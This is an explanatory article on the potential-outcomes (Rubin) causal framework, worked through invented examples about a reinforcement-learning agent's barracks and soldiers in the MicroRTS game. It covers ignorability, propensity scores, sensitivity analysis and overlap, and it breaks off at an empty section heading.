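# The Rubin causal framework (potential outcomes) and its use for finding how features affect one another without a causal graph given in advance

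## What is the potential-outcomes framework, and what does it say about features?

In statistics, the potential-outcomes framework, or Rubin causal model, defines the effect of a treatment on a person, a plot of land or any other object as the outcome that object would have with the treatment minus the outcome it would have without it. Medical researchers, economists and social scientists use the framework to plan experiments and to draw causal conclusions from non-experimental data. Some computer scientists now apply it to AI systems whose behaviour is hard to explain by examining their internal workings.

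### Features of play

For example, *CausalXRL* (Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller, 2026) studies a program trained to play MicroRTS, a small war game for AI research. Two players gather resources, build, produce soldiers and try to destroy each other. A base produces only workers, while a barracks, which takes 5 resources to build, produces Light, Heavy and Ranged soldiers.

Each player is an agent, a program that observes a situation and acts in it. The agent learns by reinforcement learning, in which it plays many games and the training process adjusts it towards actions that bring more reward. Training produces a policy, the rule for choosing an action in each state. A state is the whole situation at one moment. MicroRTS stores 27 values for every square of a 16-by-16 map, so a single state contains 6,912 numbers, and the policy that acts on them is typically a large neural network. An agent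 may play very well even though nobody can work out its strategy by inspecting those numbers or the network.

An analyst therefore works with features, which are measured quantities that describe the state. In MicroRTS, Zhang and colleagues use counts that experts in such games nominated, such as how many barracks one side owns or how many Heavy soldiers the other side has. The analyst wants to know which features affect which others when this agent plays, for example whether a second barracks leads to more Light soldiers, or whether the agent's Ranged soldiers reduce the number of enemy Heavy soldiers.

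Correlation does not settle such questions. Both players build up their forces as a game goes on, so across many recorded games the agent's barracks and the enemy's Heavy soldiers will tend to increase together, even if neither influences the other. Zhang and colleagues add elapsed time to their features because a model without it could link things that merely happen at the same stage of play. Correlation also has no direction, so it cannot show that barracks produce Light soldiers under the rules of the game, rather than the reverse.

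### Two outcomes for every unit

A unit is the thing that receives a treatment and has an outcome, such as a patient in a drug trial. In the game, a unit is one state at one moment. (Players of strategy games also call a single soldier a unit, which is a different use of the word.) The treatment is the variable whose effect the analyst asks about, the outcome is the variable it may affect, and the covariates are the other variables the analyst holds fixed in the comparison.

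Suppose the treatment is a second barracks: 1 if the agent has it, 0 if it has only one barracks. The outcome is the number of Light soldiers it owns 200 steps later, and one covariate is whether it has many workers or few. Every state then has two potential outcomes. Y(1) is the number of Light soldiers the agent would own if it had the second barracks, and Y(0) is the number it would own if it did not. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, stress that these are two distinct variables and not two readings of the same one. Both belong to the state, whichever treatment it actually gets. The individual effect for state i is the difference between them:

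Individual effect = Yᵢ(1) − Yᵢ(0)

With invented numbers, six states might look like this.

| State | Workers | Y(1) | Y(0) | Individual effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | many | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| B | many | 8 | 5 | 3 |
| C | many | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| D | few | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| E | few | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| F | few | 1 | 2 | −1 |

In state F the second barracks does harm, which is unsurprising because the 5 resources spent on it could have bought two Light soldiers.

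Nobody ever sees this full table, because at each moment the agent either has the second barracks or does not, and the game continues from there. If the agent has it in states A, B and E, the records contain only the following.

| State | Workers | Second barracks? | Y(1) | Y(0) | Individual effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | many | yes | 7 | ? | ? |
| B | many | yes | 8 | ? | ? |
| C | many | no | ? | 5 | ? |
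| D | few | no | ? | 2 | ? |
| E | few | yes | 3 | ? | ? |
| F | few | no | ? | 2 | ? |

We cannot observe both potential outcomes on the same unit, so we cannot observe the effect on that unit. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, named this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference. For example, a fourth grader who spends a year on a new arithmetic course cannot also spend that year on the standard one. Wang and colleagues describe causal inference in this framework as a missing-data problem, though an awkward one, because collecting more data does not fill the gaps. Another thousand recorded games would add rows to the table, but each new row would also be missing a potential outcome.

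Holland distinguishes two ways round the problem, both of which depend on untestable assumptions. The scientific solution is to assume that things stay the same. Someone who flicks a light switch feels sure of having seen its effect because the light was off a moment ago and would presumably have stayed off. They would lose that confidence if the light had been flickering all evening for no apparent reason. Reloading a saved game and playing on from the same position is close to the light switch case, but reading a file of finished games is not. The statistical solution is to estimate the average effect over many units instead of the effect on a single unit.

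### Effects on average

The average treatment effect, or ATE, is the mean of the individual effects over a population of units:

ATE = E[Y(1) − Y(0)] = E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)]

Here E stands for the mean. In the invented table, the six effects add up to 6, so the ATE is 1. The second form of the formula is the useful one because it doesn't pair the two outcomes of each unit, so one group of units can provide information about the first mean and a different group about the second.

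An ATE can hide how much individual effects vary. A second barracks adds exactly one Light soldier in only two of the six states, and in state F it reduces the number by one. Holland concedes that when individual effects vary widely, even a carefully estimated average may be irrelevant to the unit someone cares about. In an example that Wang and colleagues repeat, someone offers you $10,000 for correctly predicting a coin flip, and you guess heads and lose. Guessing heads rather than tails has no effect on average, but on that flip it cost you $10,000.

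The conditional average treatment effect, or CATE, goes part of the way back towards the individual. It is the mean effect among units with the same covariate values x:

CATE(x) = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = x]

In the table it is 2 for states with many workers and 0 for states with few. These two numbers are more informative for someone studying an agent, because they show when the barracks matters. The agent can use a second barracks only when it has enough workers to supply it.

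Both quantities still depend on half-empty columns. An analyst with only the second table would probably begin by comparing the two groups. The states with a second barracks end up with 6 Light soldiers on average, and the states without one end up with 3. This difference of 3 is three times the true ATE. Holland calls such a raw difference the prima facie causal effect.

It is possible to see where the excess comes from, because in the invented case the full table is at hand. In states A, B and E the second barracks really does add 2 soldiers on average. That is more than it adds across all six, since this agent happens to build mostly where building pays. The remaining 1 has nothing to do with barracks. Without the extra building, A, B and E would have averaged 4 Light soldiers, against 3 for the other states, because two of the three had many workers to begin with. In general:

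E[Y | T = 1] − E[Y | T = 0] = (average effect on the treated) + (E[Y(0) | T = 1] − E[Y(0) | T = 0])

where T is the treatment received and Y the outcome observed. Holland derives the version for an effect that is the same on every unit, and the final bracket is there too. It vanishes only if the treated units would have done no better and no worse than the others without treatment.

### What random assignment does

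Now suppose that someone intervenes in the game and picks at random which three of the six states get the second barracks. There are 20 ways to pick three, and some give estimates far from the true ATE of 1. The difference between the groups is 5 if A, B and C are picked, and −3 if D, E and F are. The mean over all 20 is exactly 1.

This works because every state has the same chance of landing in either group. The states with the extra barracks are then a fair sample of the whole Y(1) column, and the rest are a fair sample of the whole Y(0) column. When the agent decides, E[Y(1)] and E[Y(1) | T = 1] can differ, since the first is a mean over all states and the second only over those where the agent built. A lottery makes the treatment independent of the potential outcomes, and the two means coincide. The same holds for Y(0), so that

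E[Y | T = 1] − E[Y | T = 0] = E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)] = ATE

Random assignment solves the problem only on average. With six states, chance differences between the groups can obscure the effect, which is why trials use many units. Even a very large trial doesn't reveal the unobserved outcomes marked by question marks in the individual rows.

### Where the framework came from

The notation began in a 1923 paper on comparing crop varieties by the Polish statistician Jerzy Neyman. *On the Application of Probability Theory to Agricultural Experiments* (Splawa-Neyman, Dabrowska and Speed, 1990) presents part of that paper in English. Neyman imagined an urn for each variety, containing one ball for each plot of the field. Each ball was marked with the "unknown potential yield" of that variety on that plot. Drawing a ball from one urn made the balls for the same plot disappear from all the others, so only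 one variety's yield could be observed on each plot. Some sixty years later, Holland named this limit the fundamental problem of causal inference.

Neyman showed that the difference between the average observed yields of two varieties equals, in expectation, the difference between their true averages over the field. He also found that the margin of error depends on the correlation between the two varieties' yields on the same plot, which can't be observed because each plot gets only one variety. He advised setting the correlation to 1, which might overstate the uncertainty.

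For half a century statisticians used this notation mostly for experiments. In *Estimating Causal Effects of Treatments in Randomized and Nonrandomized Studies*, Rubin (1974) extended it to studies without random assignment. He concluded that researchers should randomize whenever they can, but that using carefully controlled nonrandomized data is reasonable and, in many cases, necessary. Holland later coined the phrase "Rubin's model", while noting that Rubin would trace the ideas to Ronald Fisher, the founder of modern experimental design.

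Causal inference was slow to gain acceptance in statistics. Cinelli, Feller and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges in Statistics*, recall that as late as the 1990s very few articles in statistics journals explicitly addressed causality, and textbooks seldom went beyond warning that correlation is not causation. They still regard randomization as the gold standard. The US Food and Drug Administration came to insist on it for new drugs, and large technology companies run hundreds of thousands of randomized experiments a year on their own products.

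### Features as treatments

Holland says that the effect of a cause is always relative to another cause, so "the effect of barracks on Light soldiers" has no definite meaning until the analyst names two values of the barracks feature to compare, say two barracks against one. He also requires that each unit could have received either treatment. By that rule, a pupil's schooling can be a cause of a test score, but the pupil's race or gender cannot. The number of barracks meets this requirement because the same position with one more building is still a position in the game. Elapsed time is a harder case because it is not obvious what it would mean for the same state to have arisen 500 steps earlier.

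The analyst also has to measure the outcome after the treatment, so a feature's role depends on when it is measured. For example, the number of Light soldiers is a covariate when measured now and an outcome when measured 200 steps later.

Which other features to hold fixed depends on how they relate to the treatment and the outcome. These relations are usually recorded in a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects. A graph in which no chain of arrows leads back to its start is called a directed acyclic graph, or DAG. Hardt and Recht (2021) give examples of the main patterns in *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*, a machine learning textbook. A confounder is a common cause of treatment and outcome. In their imaginary population, lack of exercise leads to both excess weight and heart disease. Heart disease affects 1 in 3 overweight people and 1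 in 6 people overall, but making everyone overweight would leave the rate at 1 in 6. Holding exercise fixed removes the false link. A mediator is a variable through which the treatment acts. In 1973, Berkeley admitted about 44 percent of male applicants and 35 percent of female ones, and one plausible reading is that gender influenced the choice of department, which in turn influenced the chance of admission. (Such graphs routinely include causes that Holland would not allow.) Holding a mediator fixed removes part of the effect under study. A collider is a variable that two others both affect. If either of two unrelated diseases is enough to put a person in hospital, then hospital patients with one disease are less likely to have the other, and an analyst who looks only at patients will find a link that does not exist in the population.

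CausalXRL, a method by Zhang and colleagues, applies the potential-outcomes framework to features of play without a causal graph given in advance. An earlier method for explaining agents needed experts to draw that graph first. CausalXRL estimates the effect of one feature on another from recorded games and uses the estimates to draw the graph's arrows. In those games, the agents' policies, rather than random assignment, determined how many barracks each player had. The method therefore relies on ignorability, the assumption that among states with equal covariates, the treatment received is independent of the potential outcomes.

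## When does observed data reveal a causal effect?

Suppose an analyst takes 200 states from recorded games, 100 from early in play and 100 from late. The agent has a barracks in 20 of the early states and 80 of the late ones. The analyst wants to know whether having a barracks makes the agent more likely to gain a Ranged soldier within the next 200 steps. An agent without a barracks can still gain one, because it may build a barracks in that time. The counts below are invented.

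| Stage | Barracks? | States | Gained a Ranged soldier | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | yes | 20 | 6 | 0.3 |
| Early | no | 80 | 8 | 0.1 |
| Late | yes | 80 | 56 | 0.7 |
| Late | no | 20 | 10 | 0.5 |

The agent gained a Ranged soldier in 62 of the 100 states with a barracks and in 18 of the 100 without one. The raw difference is 0.62 − 0.18 = 0.44, but within each stage of play the difference is 0.20. The raw difference is larger because most of the states with a barracks come from late in play, when the agent gains Ranged soldiers more often with or without a barracks.

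To remove this distortion, the analyst compares states within each stage and then averages the two differences, giving each stage its share of all 200 states:

0.5 × (0.3 − 0.1) + 0.5 × (0.7 − 0.5) = 0.20

Statisticians call this adjusting for the stage of play. A formula in Wang and colleagues shows that the raw and adjusted figures differ only in how they weight the stages. The raw comparison gives the late stage a weight of 0.8 among states with a barracks and 0.2 among those without one, while adjustment gives it 0.5 in both groups.

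The calculated value of 0.20 is the effect of a barracks only if the assumptions of consistency, SUTVA, ignorability and overlap hold. Overlap here means that each stage contains some states with a barracks and some without.

### One version of each treatment

Consistency is the assumption that the observed outcome equals the potential outcome for the treatment actually received. If A is the treatment a unit receives (written T earlier), then Y = Y(1) when A = 1, and Y = Y(0) when A = 0. *From What Ifs to Insights* (2025), a comparison of causal inference with explainable AI, puts both cases in one line:

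Y = A · Y(1) + (1 − A) · Y(0)

The equation assumes that Y(1) is a single number, so SUTVA requires each treatment value to have only one version. A drug trial meets this requirement if every patient in the treated group takes the same pill at the same dose. Wang and colleagues mention obesity, meaning a body mass index above 30, as a classic case that does not. An obese person could reach an index of 25 through diet, exercise, surgery or illness, which affect the heart differently, so their risk of heart disease at 25 has no single value.

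Features of play easily run into the same problem. Suppose the treatment is "one more Ranged soldier" and the outcome is the number of enemy Heavy soldiers a little later. The feature is 1 higher whether the agent built another Ranged soldier or an existing one survived an attack that would otherwise have killed it. The built soldier costs 2 resources and appears beside the barracks, while the surviving one costs nothing extra and is probably in the middle of a fight. The feature is also the same wherever the soldier stands, although a Ranged soldier in MicroRTS can only hit targets up to 3 squares away.

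If the data mix such versions, the estimate is an average over them, weighted by how often this agent produced each one. Suppose that an extra Ranged soldier near the enemy removes one Heavy soldier and an extra one far away removes none. The estimated effect will be −0.5 for an agent that keeps half of its Ranged soldiers forward and −0.1 for an agent that keeps a tenth of them forward, although both play by the same rules. An analyst can restore consistency by defining the treatment more narrowly, for example as a new Ranged soldier placed on a particular square next to the barracks without spending resources. The counts that Zhang and colleagues use do not record where a soldier stands or how it got there, so an analyst cannot use them to separate the versions.

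### Separate units

SUTVA also rules out interference, where one unit's treatment affects another unit's outcome. Vaccination is the usual example of interference, because a person's risk of infection depends on whether their neighbours are vaccinated. Rosenbaum and Rubin (1983), in *The central role of the propensity score in observational studies*, mention units that compete for resources. Two separate games played by a fully trained agent satisfy the requirement, since a barracks in one game cannot change anything in the other. If the agent kept learning between games, they might not satisfy it.

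States from the same game are not separate in this way. Zhang and colleagues replay games, store a new record whenever the features change, and pool the records. A barracks that stands at step 300 usually still stands at step 310. The Light soldiers it produces in between are part of the outcome in one record and part of the covariates in the next. The treatment in one record therefore influences the outcomes in many later ones.

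Holland gives two conditions for using one unit repeatedly. The response must not depend on when it is measured, which he calls temporal stability, and earlier exposures must not affect later responses, which he calls causal transience. A light switch nearly meets both conditions, but a game meets neither, because building a barracks at step 300 changes the rest of play.

Covariates that described the whole game state would partly solve this problem. In a game of this kind, the past affects the future only through the present state, so an earlier barracks could then influence a later outcome only through things the analyst already holds fixed. Counts of soldiers and buildings fall well short of describing the whole state. A thousand records from ten games also contain much less evidence than a thousand records from a thousand games, so margins of error that treat the records as independent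 will be too narrow. Drawing a single state from each game avoids both problems but discards most of the data.

### Can a feature be a cause at all?

Holland requires that each unit could have received either treatment, so causes can be "only those things that could, in principle, be treatments in experiments". Holland and Rubin made up the motto "no causation without manipulation" for this view, as Greiner recalls in *Causation and Manipulation*.

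Holland applies the rule to three explanations of why a student did well on an exam: she is a woman, she studied, or her teacher coached her. Coaching is clearly a cause, but being a woman is not, because in Holland's view changing that would make her a different unit. Studying is a hard case because it was her own choice. An experimenter could prevent her from studying, but that would be something done to her, more like the coaching.

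The agent's barracks resemble the studying because the agent chose to build them. A state in which an experimenter added a barracks is not quite the same as one in which the agent decided to build it. Holland also quotes the statistician Oscar Kempthorne, who called it "epistemological nonsense" to speak of one trait of an individual causing another. Taken literally, this would rule out CausalXRL, whose arrows run from one trait of a game state to another.

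Not everyone accepts the restriction. Greiner asks whether researchers follow it in practice. Judea Pearl, the computer scientist who did most to develop causal graphs, published a direct reply in 2018, which Lewis (2026) summarises in *Non-Manipulable Causes*. Pearl works with a structural causal model, a set of equations that gives each variable as a function of its direct causes and noise. The operation do(A = a) deletes the equation for A, sets A to the value a, and leaves the other equations unchanged. This defines an effect of race, gender or obesity even if nobody can physically change them.

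Pearl's reply shows that such an effect can be defined, but a definition does not remove the problem of versions. The equation for enemy Heavy soldiers has to give one answer for "one more Ranged soldier", which it cannot do if the answer depends on where the soldier stands and the model leaves position out. The dispute matters less for most game features than for race, because someone with access to the program can edit a saved state and add a barracks. They would still have to decide which square it goes on and whether the agent pays for it. Holland's rule is useful even to people who reject it as philosophy, because they have to make those decisions to describe the experiment.

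### Ignorability

Even when the treatment is well defined, the comparison relies on ignorability, which means that treatment is independent of the potential outcomes among units with equal covariates. In the barracks example, the early states with a barracks and those without one must be equally likely to gain Ranged soldiers if none of them had a barracks, and also if all of them did. The same must hold for the late states.

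A lottery that gave the agent a barracks with probability 0.2 early and 0.8 late would satisfy the assumption. Barracks would be much more common in late states, but the analyst knows the stage and can adjust for it. Gorbach, de Luna and colleagues (2025), in *Complementary strengths of the Neyman-Rubin and graphical causal frameworks*, construct a numerical example of this kind, motivated by the effect of partial harvesting on a forest's later growth. The probability of treatment depends only on two covariates, and the potential outcomes depend on the same covariates plus independent noise. Ignorability therefore holds by construction, and adjusting for them recovers the true effect of −2.

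Now suppose the agent builds a barracks only when no enemy soldiers are near its base. A safe base also leaves the agent more resources for soldiers. Early states with a barracks would then have gained more Ranged soldiers even without it, so 0.20 would overstate the effect. Base safety is a confounder, and ignorability fails unless the analyst measures it.

CausalXRL is exposed to this problem. Zhang and colleagues justify ignorability by saying that their features include "all relevant state variables". In MicroRTS those features are mainly counts, but the policy responds to the complete state, including the position and health of every soldier. Two states with identical counts can differ in whether the enemy is about to attack the base, and the policy can respond to that difference even though the features omit it. The justification would be much stronger if the features captured everything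 the policy uses.

Adjusting for more covariates can also introduce bias. Gorbach and colleagues describe a case in which a covariate C is a collider, affected by two hidden causes. One of these also affects the treatment, and the other also affects the outcome. Ignoring C gives the right answer, but holding it fixed creates a link between the two hidden causes, and so between treatment and outcome. This error is known as M-bias. With the probabilities in their example, the true average effect has a magnitude of 0.16, but adjusting for C gives an estimate of only 0.06. They call this an extreme situation and cite simulations in which M-bias is rarely serious unless the dependencies are strong.

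### Deriving the adjustment formula

The adjustment formula follows from these assumptions in a few lines. Let L stand for the covariates, which in the example means the stage of play, and start with the average outcome if every unit received the treatment:

E[Y(1)] = E[ E(Y(1) | L) ]

This step uses only the arithmetic fact that the average over all states equals the average within each stage, averaged over the stages. The derivation assumes SUTVA before its first line, because without it Y(1) would not be a definite number for each state.

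E[ E(Y(1) | L) ] = E[ E(Y(1) | A = 1, L) ]

Ignorability justifies this step. Within a stage, Y(1) has the same distribution among the states that have a barracks as among all states, so its average over the states with a barracks equals its average over the whole stage. The step also needs overlap, since a stage in which no state had a barracks would leave nothing to average.

E[ E(Y(1) | A = 1, L) ] = E[ E(Y | A = 1, L) ]

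This is consistency. In states that have a barracks, the observed outcome is Y(1). The right-hand side now contains only quantities that the analyst can observe. The same steps work for Y(0), and subtracting one result from the other gives

ATE = E[ E(Y | A = 1, L) − E(Y | A = 0, L) ]

In the example, E[Y(1)] is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.50, and E[Y(0)] is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.30. The difference is 0.20, as calculated at the start.

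The derivation never uses Y(1) and Y(0) together, so it needs only weak ignorability, which means that, given L, the treatment is independent of Y(1) and of Y(0) separately. Strong ignorability, as Rosenbaum and Rubin defined it, requires the treatment to be jointly independent of Y(1) and Y(0) given L, and also requires overlap.

Weak ignorability can hold when strong ignorability fails, as an artificial example shows. Suppose that each unit's potential outcomes are two independent tosses of a fair coin, scored 1 or 0, and that a unit receives the treatment exactly when the tosses agree. Knowing only Y(1) or only Y(0) doesn't help predict the treatment, so weak ignorability holds. Knowing both is enough to determine the treatment, so strong ignorability fails. The adjustment formula still gives the correct ATE, which is 0, even though the treatment has no effect on the units that receive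 it and would change the outcome of every unit that doesn't. It is hard to think of real processes that behave like this, and the distinction seldom matters in applied work.

### The propensity score

The stage of play has only two values, so it is easy to find early states to compare with other early states. With twenty covariates, hardly any two states will match exactly. Rosenbaum and Rubin proved that the analyst can match on a single number instead. It is the propensity score, the probability of receiving the treatment given the covariates:

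e(L) = P(A = 1 | L)

In the example, the score is 0.2 for early states and 0.8 for late ones. By the theorem, if treatment is strongly ignorable given L, it is also strongly ignorable given e(L) alone.

It holds because treated and untreated units with the same score have the same mix of covariates. Suppose the agent has many workers in 60 of the 100 early states and few in the other 40, and has a barracks in 12 of the 60 and 8 of the 40. The score is then 0.2 in both groups. The agent has many workers in 12 of the 20 states with a barracks and in 48 of the 80 without, which is 60 percent in each case. The number of workers therefore can't distort a comparison between the 20 and the 80, however strongly it affects the outcome, so the analyst may pool the states with many workers and those with few.

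The proof extends this balance to the potential outcomes. Consider the units that share a particular score and particular values of Y(1) and Y(0). Their chance of treatment is the average of the chances for the different covariate values among them:

P(A = 1 | Y(1), Y(0), e(L)) = E[ P(A = 1 | Y(1), Y(0), L) | Y(1), Y(0), e(L) ]

Under strong ignorability, the probability inside the average does not depend on Y(1) or Y(0), so it equals e(L). The average is taken over units with the same e(L), so it also equals e(L). Among these units, the chance of treatment therefore does not depend on the potential outcomes, which is what ignorability given the score means.

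Rosenbaum and Rubin also showed that any summary of the covariates loses the balance if it groups units with different scores. In a randomized experiment the experimenter knows the score, but an analyst of recorded games has to estimate it. The score balances only the covariates that go into it. If L leaves out the safety of the base, states with equal scores can still differ in how safe the base is.

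### Why data cannot confirm ignorability

An analyst cannot check ignorability from the records, because it is a claim about outcomes that nobody observes. In the records, early states without a barracks gained a Ranged soldier 10 percent of the time. To check the assumption, the analyst would also need to know how often the early states with a barracks would have gained a Ranged soldier without the barracks.

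The 200 states are compatible with different answers. If ignorability holds, the early states with a barracks would have had a chance of 0.1 without it, the late ones 0.5, and the average effect is 0.20. But barracks may also have no effect in these 200 steps. In that case, the early states with a barracks would have had a chance of 0.3 without it, and the late ones 0.7, because the agent builds where its base is safe. The states without a barracks would have stayed at 0.1 and 0.5 even with one. Both accounts predict the same table. A million more records would give more precise estimates of the four shares but would not show which account is correct.

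Indirect checks can reveal some failures. In a placebo test, the analyst looks for an effect where none is possible, such as an effect of a barracks built at step 300 on the number of soldiers at step 200. Finding a clear "effect" would show that something is wrong with the comparison. Passing the test proves much less, and Höltgen and Williamson (2024), in *Formalising causal inference as prediction on a target population*, point out that placebo tests rely on untestable assumptions of their own.

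### How strong would a hidden cause have to be?

The data cannot rule out a hidden confounder, but sensitivity analysis calculates how strong one would have to be to overturn a result. Paul Rosenbaum's bounds compare two units with equal covariates, which would have equal odds of treatment if the covariates included every confounder. Rosenbaum lets a hidden factor make one unit's odds up to Γ times the other's, and calculates the smallest and largest possible p-values for each Γ. If a finding remains significant at Γ = 2, a hidden factor would have to more than double the odds of treatment to make it lose significance.

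The E-value, which Tyler VanderWeele and Peng Ding introduced in 2017, also takes account of how strongly the hidden factor affects the outcome. It applies to a risk ratio, RR, which is the chance of the outcome with treatment divided by the chance without. The E-value is the smallest risk ratio that the hidden factor would need with both the treatment and the outcome to account for the whole estimate. For RR above 1,

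E-value = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

In the late states RR is 0.7 / 0.5 = 1.4, so the E-value is 1.4 + √(1.4 × 0.4), or about 2.15. To see what this means, suppose the base is safe in every late state with a barracks and in 46.5 percent of those without, a ratio of 2.15. Suppose also that, with or without a barracks, the chance of gaining a Ranged soldier is 0.70 when the base is safe and 0.326 when it is not, again a ratio of 2.15. Late states without a barracks would then gain a Ranged soldier with probability 0.465 × 0.70 + 0.535 × 0.326 = 0.50, as in the table.

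In the early states, RR is 3 and the E-value is 5.45. This estimate looks much more robust than the one for the other stage, even though a barracks appears to add the same 0.20 to the chance in both. The E-values differ because they depend on ratios, and 0.3 is a much larger multiple of 0.1 than 0.7 is of 0.5.

Carlos Cinelli and Chad Hazlett's robustness value serves a similar purpose for linear regression. It is the share of the remaining variation in both treatment and outcome that a hidden factor would have to explain to bring the estimate down to zero. For the 200 states, it is about 18 percent. The stage of play explains 36 percent of the variation in which states have a barracks, and 13 percent of the variation in the outcome that barracks leave unexplained. A hidden feature that explained the same shares of the remaining variation would be more than enough to bring the estimate to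 zero. Sensitivity analysis does not show whether this agent reacts to threats that strongly.

### Predictions in place of counterfactuals

Höltgen and Williamson object to relying so heavily on ignorability, which nobody can test. They recount an exchange in which Pearl complained that he had never found anyone who could explain the assumption in the language of the people who have to judge it, and the economist Guido Imbens replied that it is so well studied that its name is probably enough. They also doubt that most social data come from a true probability distribution, since the relations between variables such as age, education and unemployment keep changing. This doubt applies less to a trained agent, because its games follow a stable distribution as long as the policy, the opponent and the rules stay fixed.

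The complaint that counterfactuals are untestable is strongest for claims about individual units. Suppose we want to know the share of states in which the agent gains a Ranged soldier with the barracks but would not have gained one without it. Even a perfect randomized experiment that reproduced the four shares in the table could only place the answer between 0.20 and 0.40, because it never reveals both outcomes for the same state. Average effects do not have this problem. *What Counterfactuals Can Be Tested* (2012) works out in general which counterfactual statements have probabilities that experiments can determine, given what a causal graph rules out.

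Höltgen and Williamson's alternative drops the unobserved outcomes of past units and treats causal inference as prediction for a definite target population. The analyst uses the observed data to build a predictor, which gives an expected outcome for each combination of covariates and treatment. The first assumption, stable average predictions, is that the average prediction for the target population is within ε of the average prediction for the observed population. The second, calibration on the target population, is that the target population's average outcome under the treatment would be within δ of its average prediction. If both hold, that average outcome is within ε + δ of the average prediction for the observed population.

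In the barracks example, the predictor can be the four shares in the table. Its average prediction for the 200 observed states, if all of them had a barracks, is 0.50. Suppose the target is a new set of states, 60 percent of them early. The average prediction for these is 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.46. If someone then gives the agent a barracks in all of them and 45 percent gain a Ranged soldier, the total error is 0.05. The change in the mix of stages accounts for 0.04 of it, and the predictor's error on the new states accounts for the other 0.01.

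Calibration is also a weaker condition than ignorability. It allows the predictor to be too high for early states and too low for late ones, provided the errors roughly cancel. This is an advantage for estimating a policy's average result, but not for learning when a barracks helps the agent, because the predictions for both stages could be wrong even when the average is about right.

The test is also possible only after someone has applied the treatment to the target, so until then the analyst has to argue that the predictor will work. Höltgen and Williamson accept that intuitions about ignorability can help make that case. They also show how to allow for a hidden cause by increasing the error margin, ε + δ, by the most that cause could plausibly shift the average. If ε + δ is 0.05 and a hidden cause could shift the average by up to 0.10 in either direction, the prediction of 0.50 becomes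 a range from 0.35 to 0.65.

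## What if some combinations of features never occur?

Suppose the agent in the barracks example had owned a barracks in all 100 late states and gained a Ranged soldier in 70 of them, with the early states unchanged.

| Stage | Barracks? | States | Gained a Ranged soldier | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | yes | 20 | 6 | 0.3 |
| Early | no | 80 | 8 | 0.1 |
| Late | yes | 100 | 70 | 0.7 |
| Late | no | 0 | 0 | ? |

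The adjustment formula needs the share of late states without a barracks in which the agent gained a Ranged soldier, and that share is now 0 divided by 0. Overlap is the assumption that excludes such gaps. For every covariate value l that occurs in the population, it requires that

0 < P(A = 1 | L = l) < 1

The propensity score must therefore lie strictly between 0 and 1. Here it is 0.2 for early states but 1 for late ones. Ignorability doesn't help, because it only justifies using late states without a barracks to represent all late states, and every late state has a barracks.

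The records still limit the answer, because a share cannot be below 0 or above 1. If every late state would have gained a Ranged soldier without the barracks, the late effect is 0.7 − 1 = −0.3. If none would have, it is 0.7 − 0 = 0.7. The early effect is still 0.20, so the overall effect lies between

0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × (−0.3) = −0.05 and 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.45

*Non-overlap Average Treatment Effect Bounds* (Susmann, McClean and Díaz, 2025) derives this kind of interval for any outcome with a known minimum and maximum. For a yes-or-no outcome, the interval's width equals the share of units whose propensity score is 0 or 1, which is half of them here. Adding another thousand late states with a barracks would not narrow it.

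A narrower question may still have an exact answer that doesn't depend on the empty row. All the states without a barracks are early ones, so the average effect of adding a barracks to them is 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2.

### Impossible or merely unseen

A violation of overlap is structural if a combination of features cannot occur in the population, and a sampling violation if the combination can occur but is missing from the data. In *Positivity*, Zivich, Cole and Westreich (2022) illustrate a structural violation with the effect of pregnancy on heart disease among everyone living in the United States, many of whom cannot become pregnant.

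Determining which kind of violation has occurred requires knowledge from outside the data. Zivich and colleagues construct a sample in which all 15 people with a certain pair of characteristics received the treatment. Such people may always receive it, or 1 percent of them may not, in which case a group of 15 would contain no untreated person 86 percent of the time.

In the game, whether a combination can occur also depends on which positions the analyst is considering. The rules of MicroRTS permit a late position without a barracks, but this agent may never reach one. If the agent lacks a barracks in 1 percent of late states, a sample of 100 independent late states would include no such state 37 percent of the time. States from the same game are not independent, which makes a sample more likely to miss the combination.

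More games will eventually fill a sampling gap if the covariates take few values. More games help much less when a covariate is continuous or nearly so. CausalXRL includes elapsed time among its covariates, and two games will rarely have the same counts at the same step. Some kind of model is then needed to connect states that are similar but not identical.

A propensity score close to 0 or 1 also makes estimates unreliable. If the score in late play is 0.99, then 1,000 late states contain about ten without a barracks, and those ten have to represent all the others. One unusual game among them could change the result. Statisticians therefore often assume strict overlap, meaning the score always lies between η and 1 − η for some fixed η above 0, such as 0.1.

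### How a model fills the gap

A regression model gives a single number even when a row of the table is empty. The models below all reproduce the three known shares exactly, but they give different values for the missing one.

| Model | Late share without a barracks | Late effect | Overall effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A barracks adds the same amount to the chance in both stages | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
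| A barracks multiplies the odds by the same factor in both stages | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.26 |
| A barracks multiplies the chance by the same factor in both stages | 0.23 | 0.47 | 0.33 |
| Decision tree that splits on stage first | 0.70 | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| Decision tree that splits on barracks first | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

The first model gives the same 0.20 as the original data, but only because I chose those numbers to have equal effects in both stages. The two trees differ because each places the missing states in a different group. A tree that splits on stage first groups all late states together. The late states in the data all have a barracks, so the tree predicts 0.70 with or without one. The other tree groups all states without a barracks together. Those in the data are all early, so it predicts 0.10 for the missing late states too.

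CausalXRL uses BART, which adds up many small trees of this sort. Hill and Su (2013), in *Assessing lack of common support in causal inference using Bayesian nonparametrics*, point out that nothing prevents BART from extrapolating where one group is missing. They simulated 120 test results from an educational programme. Pretest scores averaged 40 among participants and 20 among the others, so there was almost nobody to compare with the higher-scoring participants. The true average effect on participants was 12.2 points. BART estimated 9.5, with a 95 percent interval from 7.7 to 11.8, and linear regression estimated 7.1.

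BART's intervals for individual pupils became much wider where there were no comparable pupils, which gave some warning, but this warning is not dependable. Wang, He and Hahn (2022) explain in *Local Gaussian process extrapolation for BART models with applications to causal inference* that standard versions of BART never split beyond the range of the data. Their predictions stay constant however far a new case lies outside that range, and their margins of error are far too small there.

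### More covariates, less overlap

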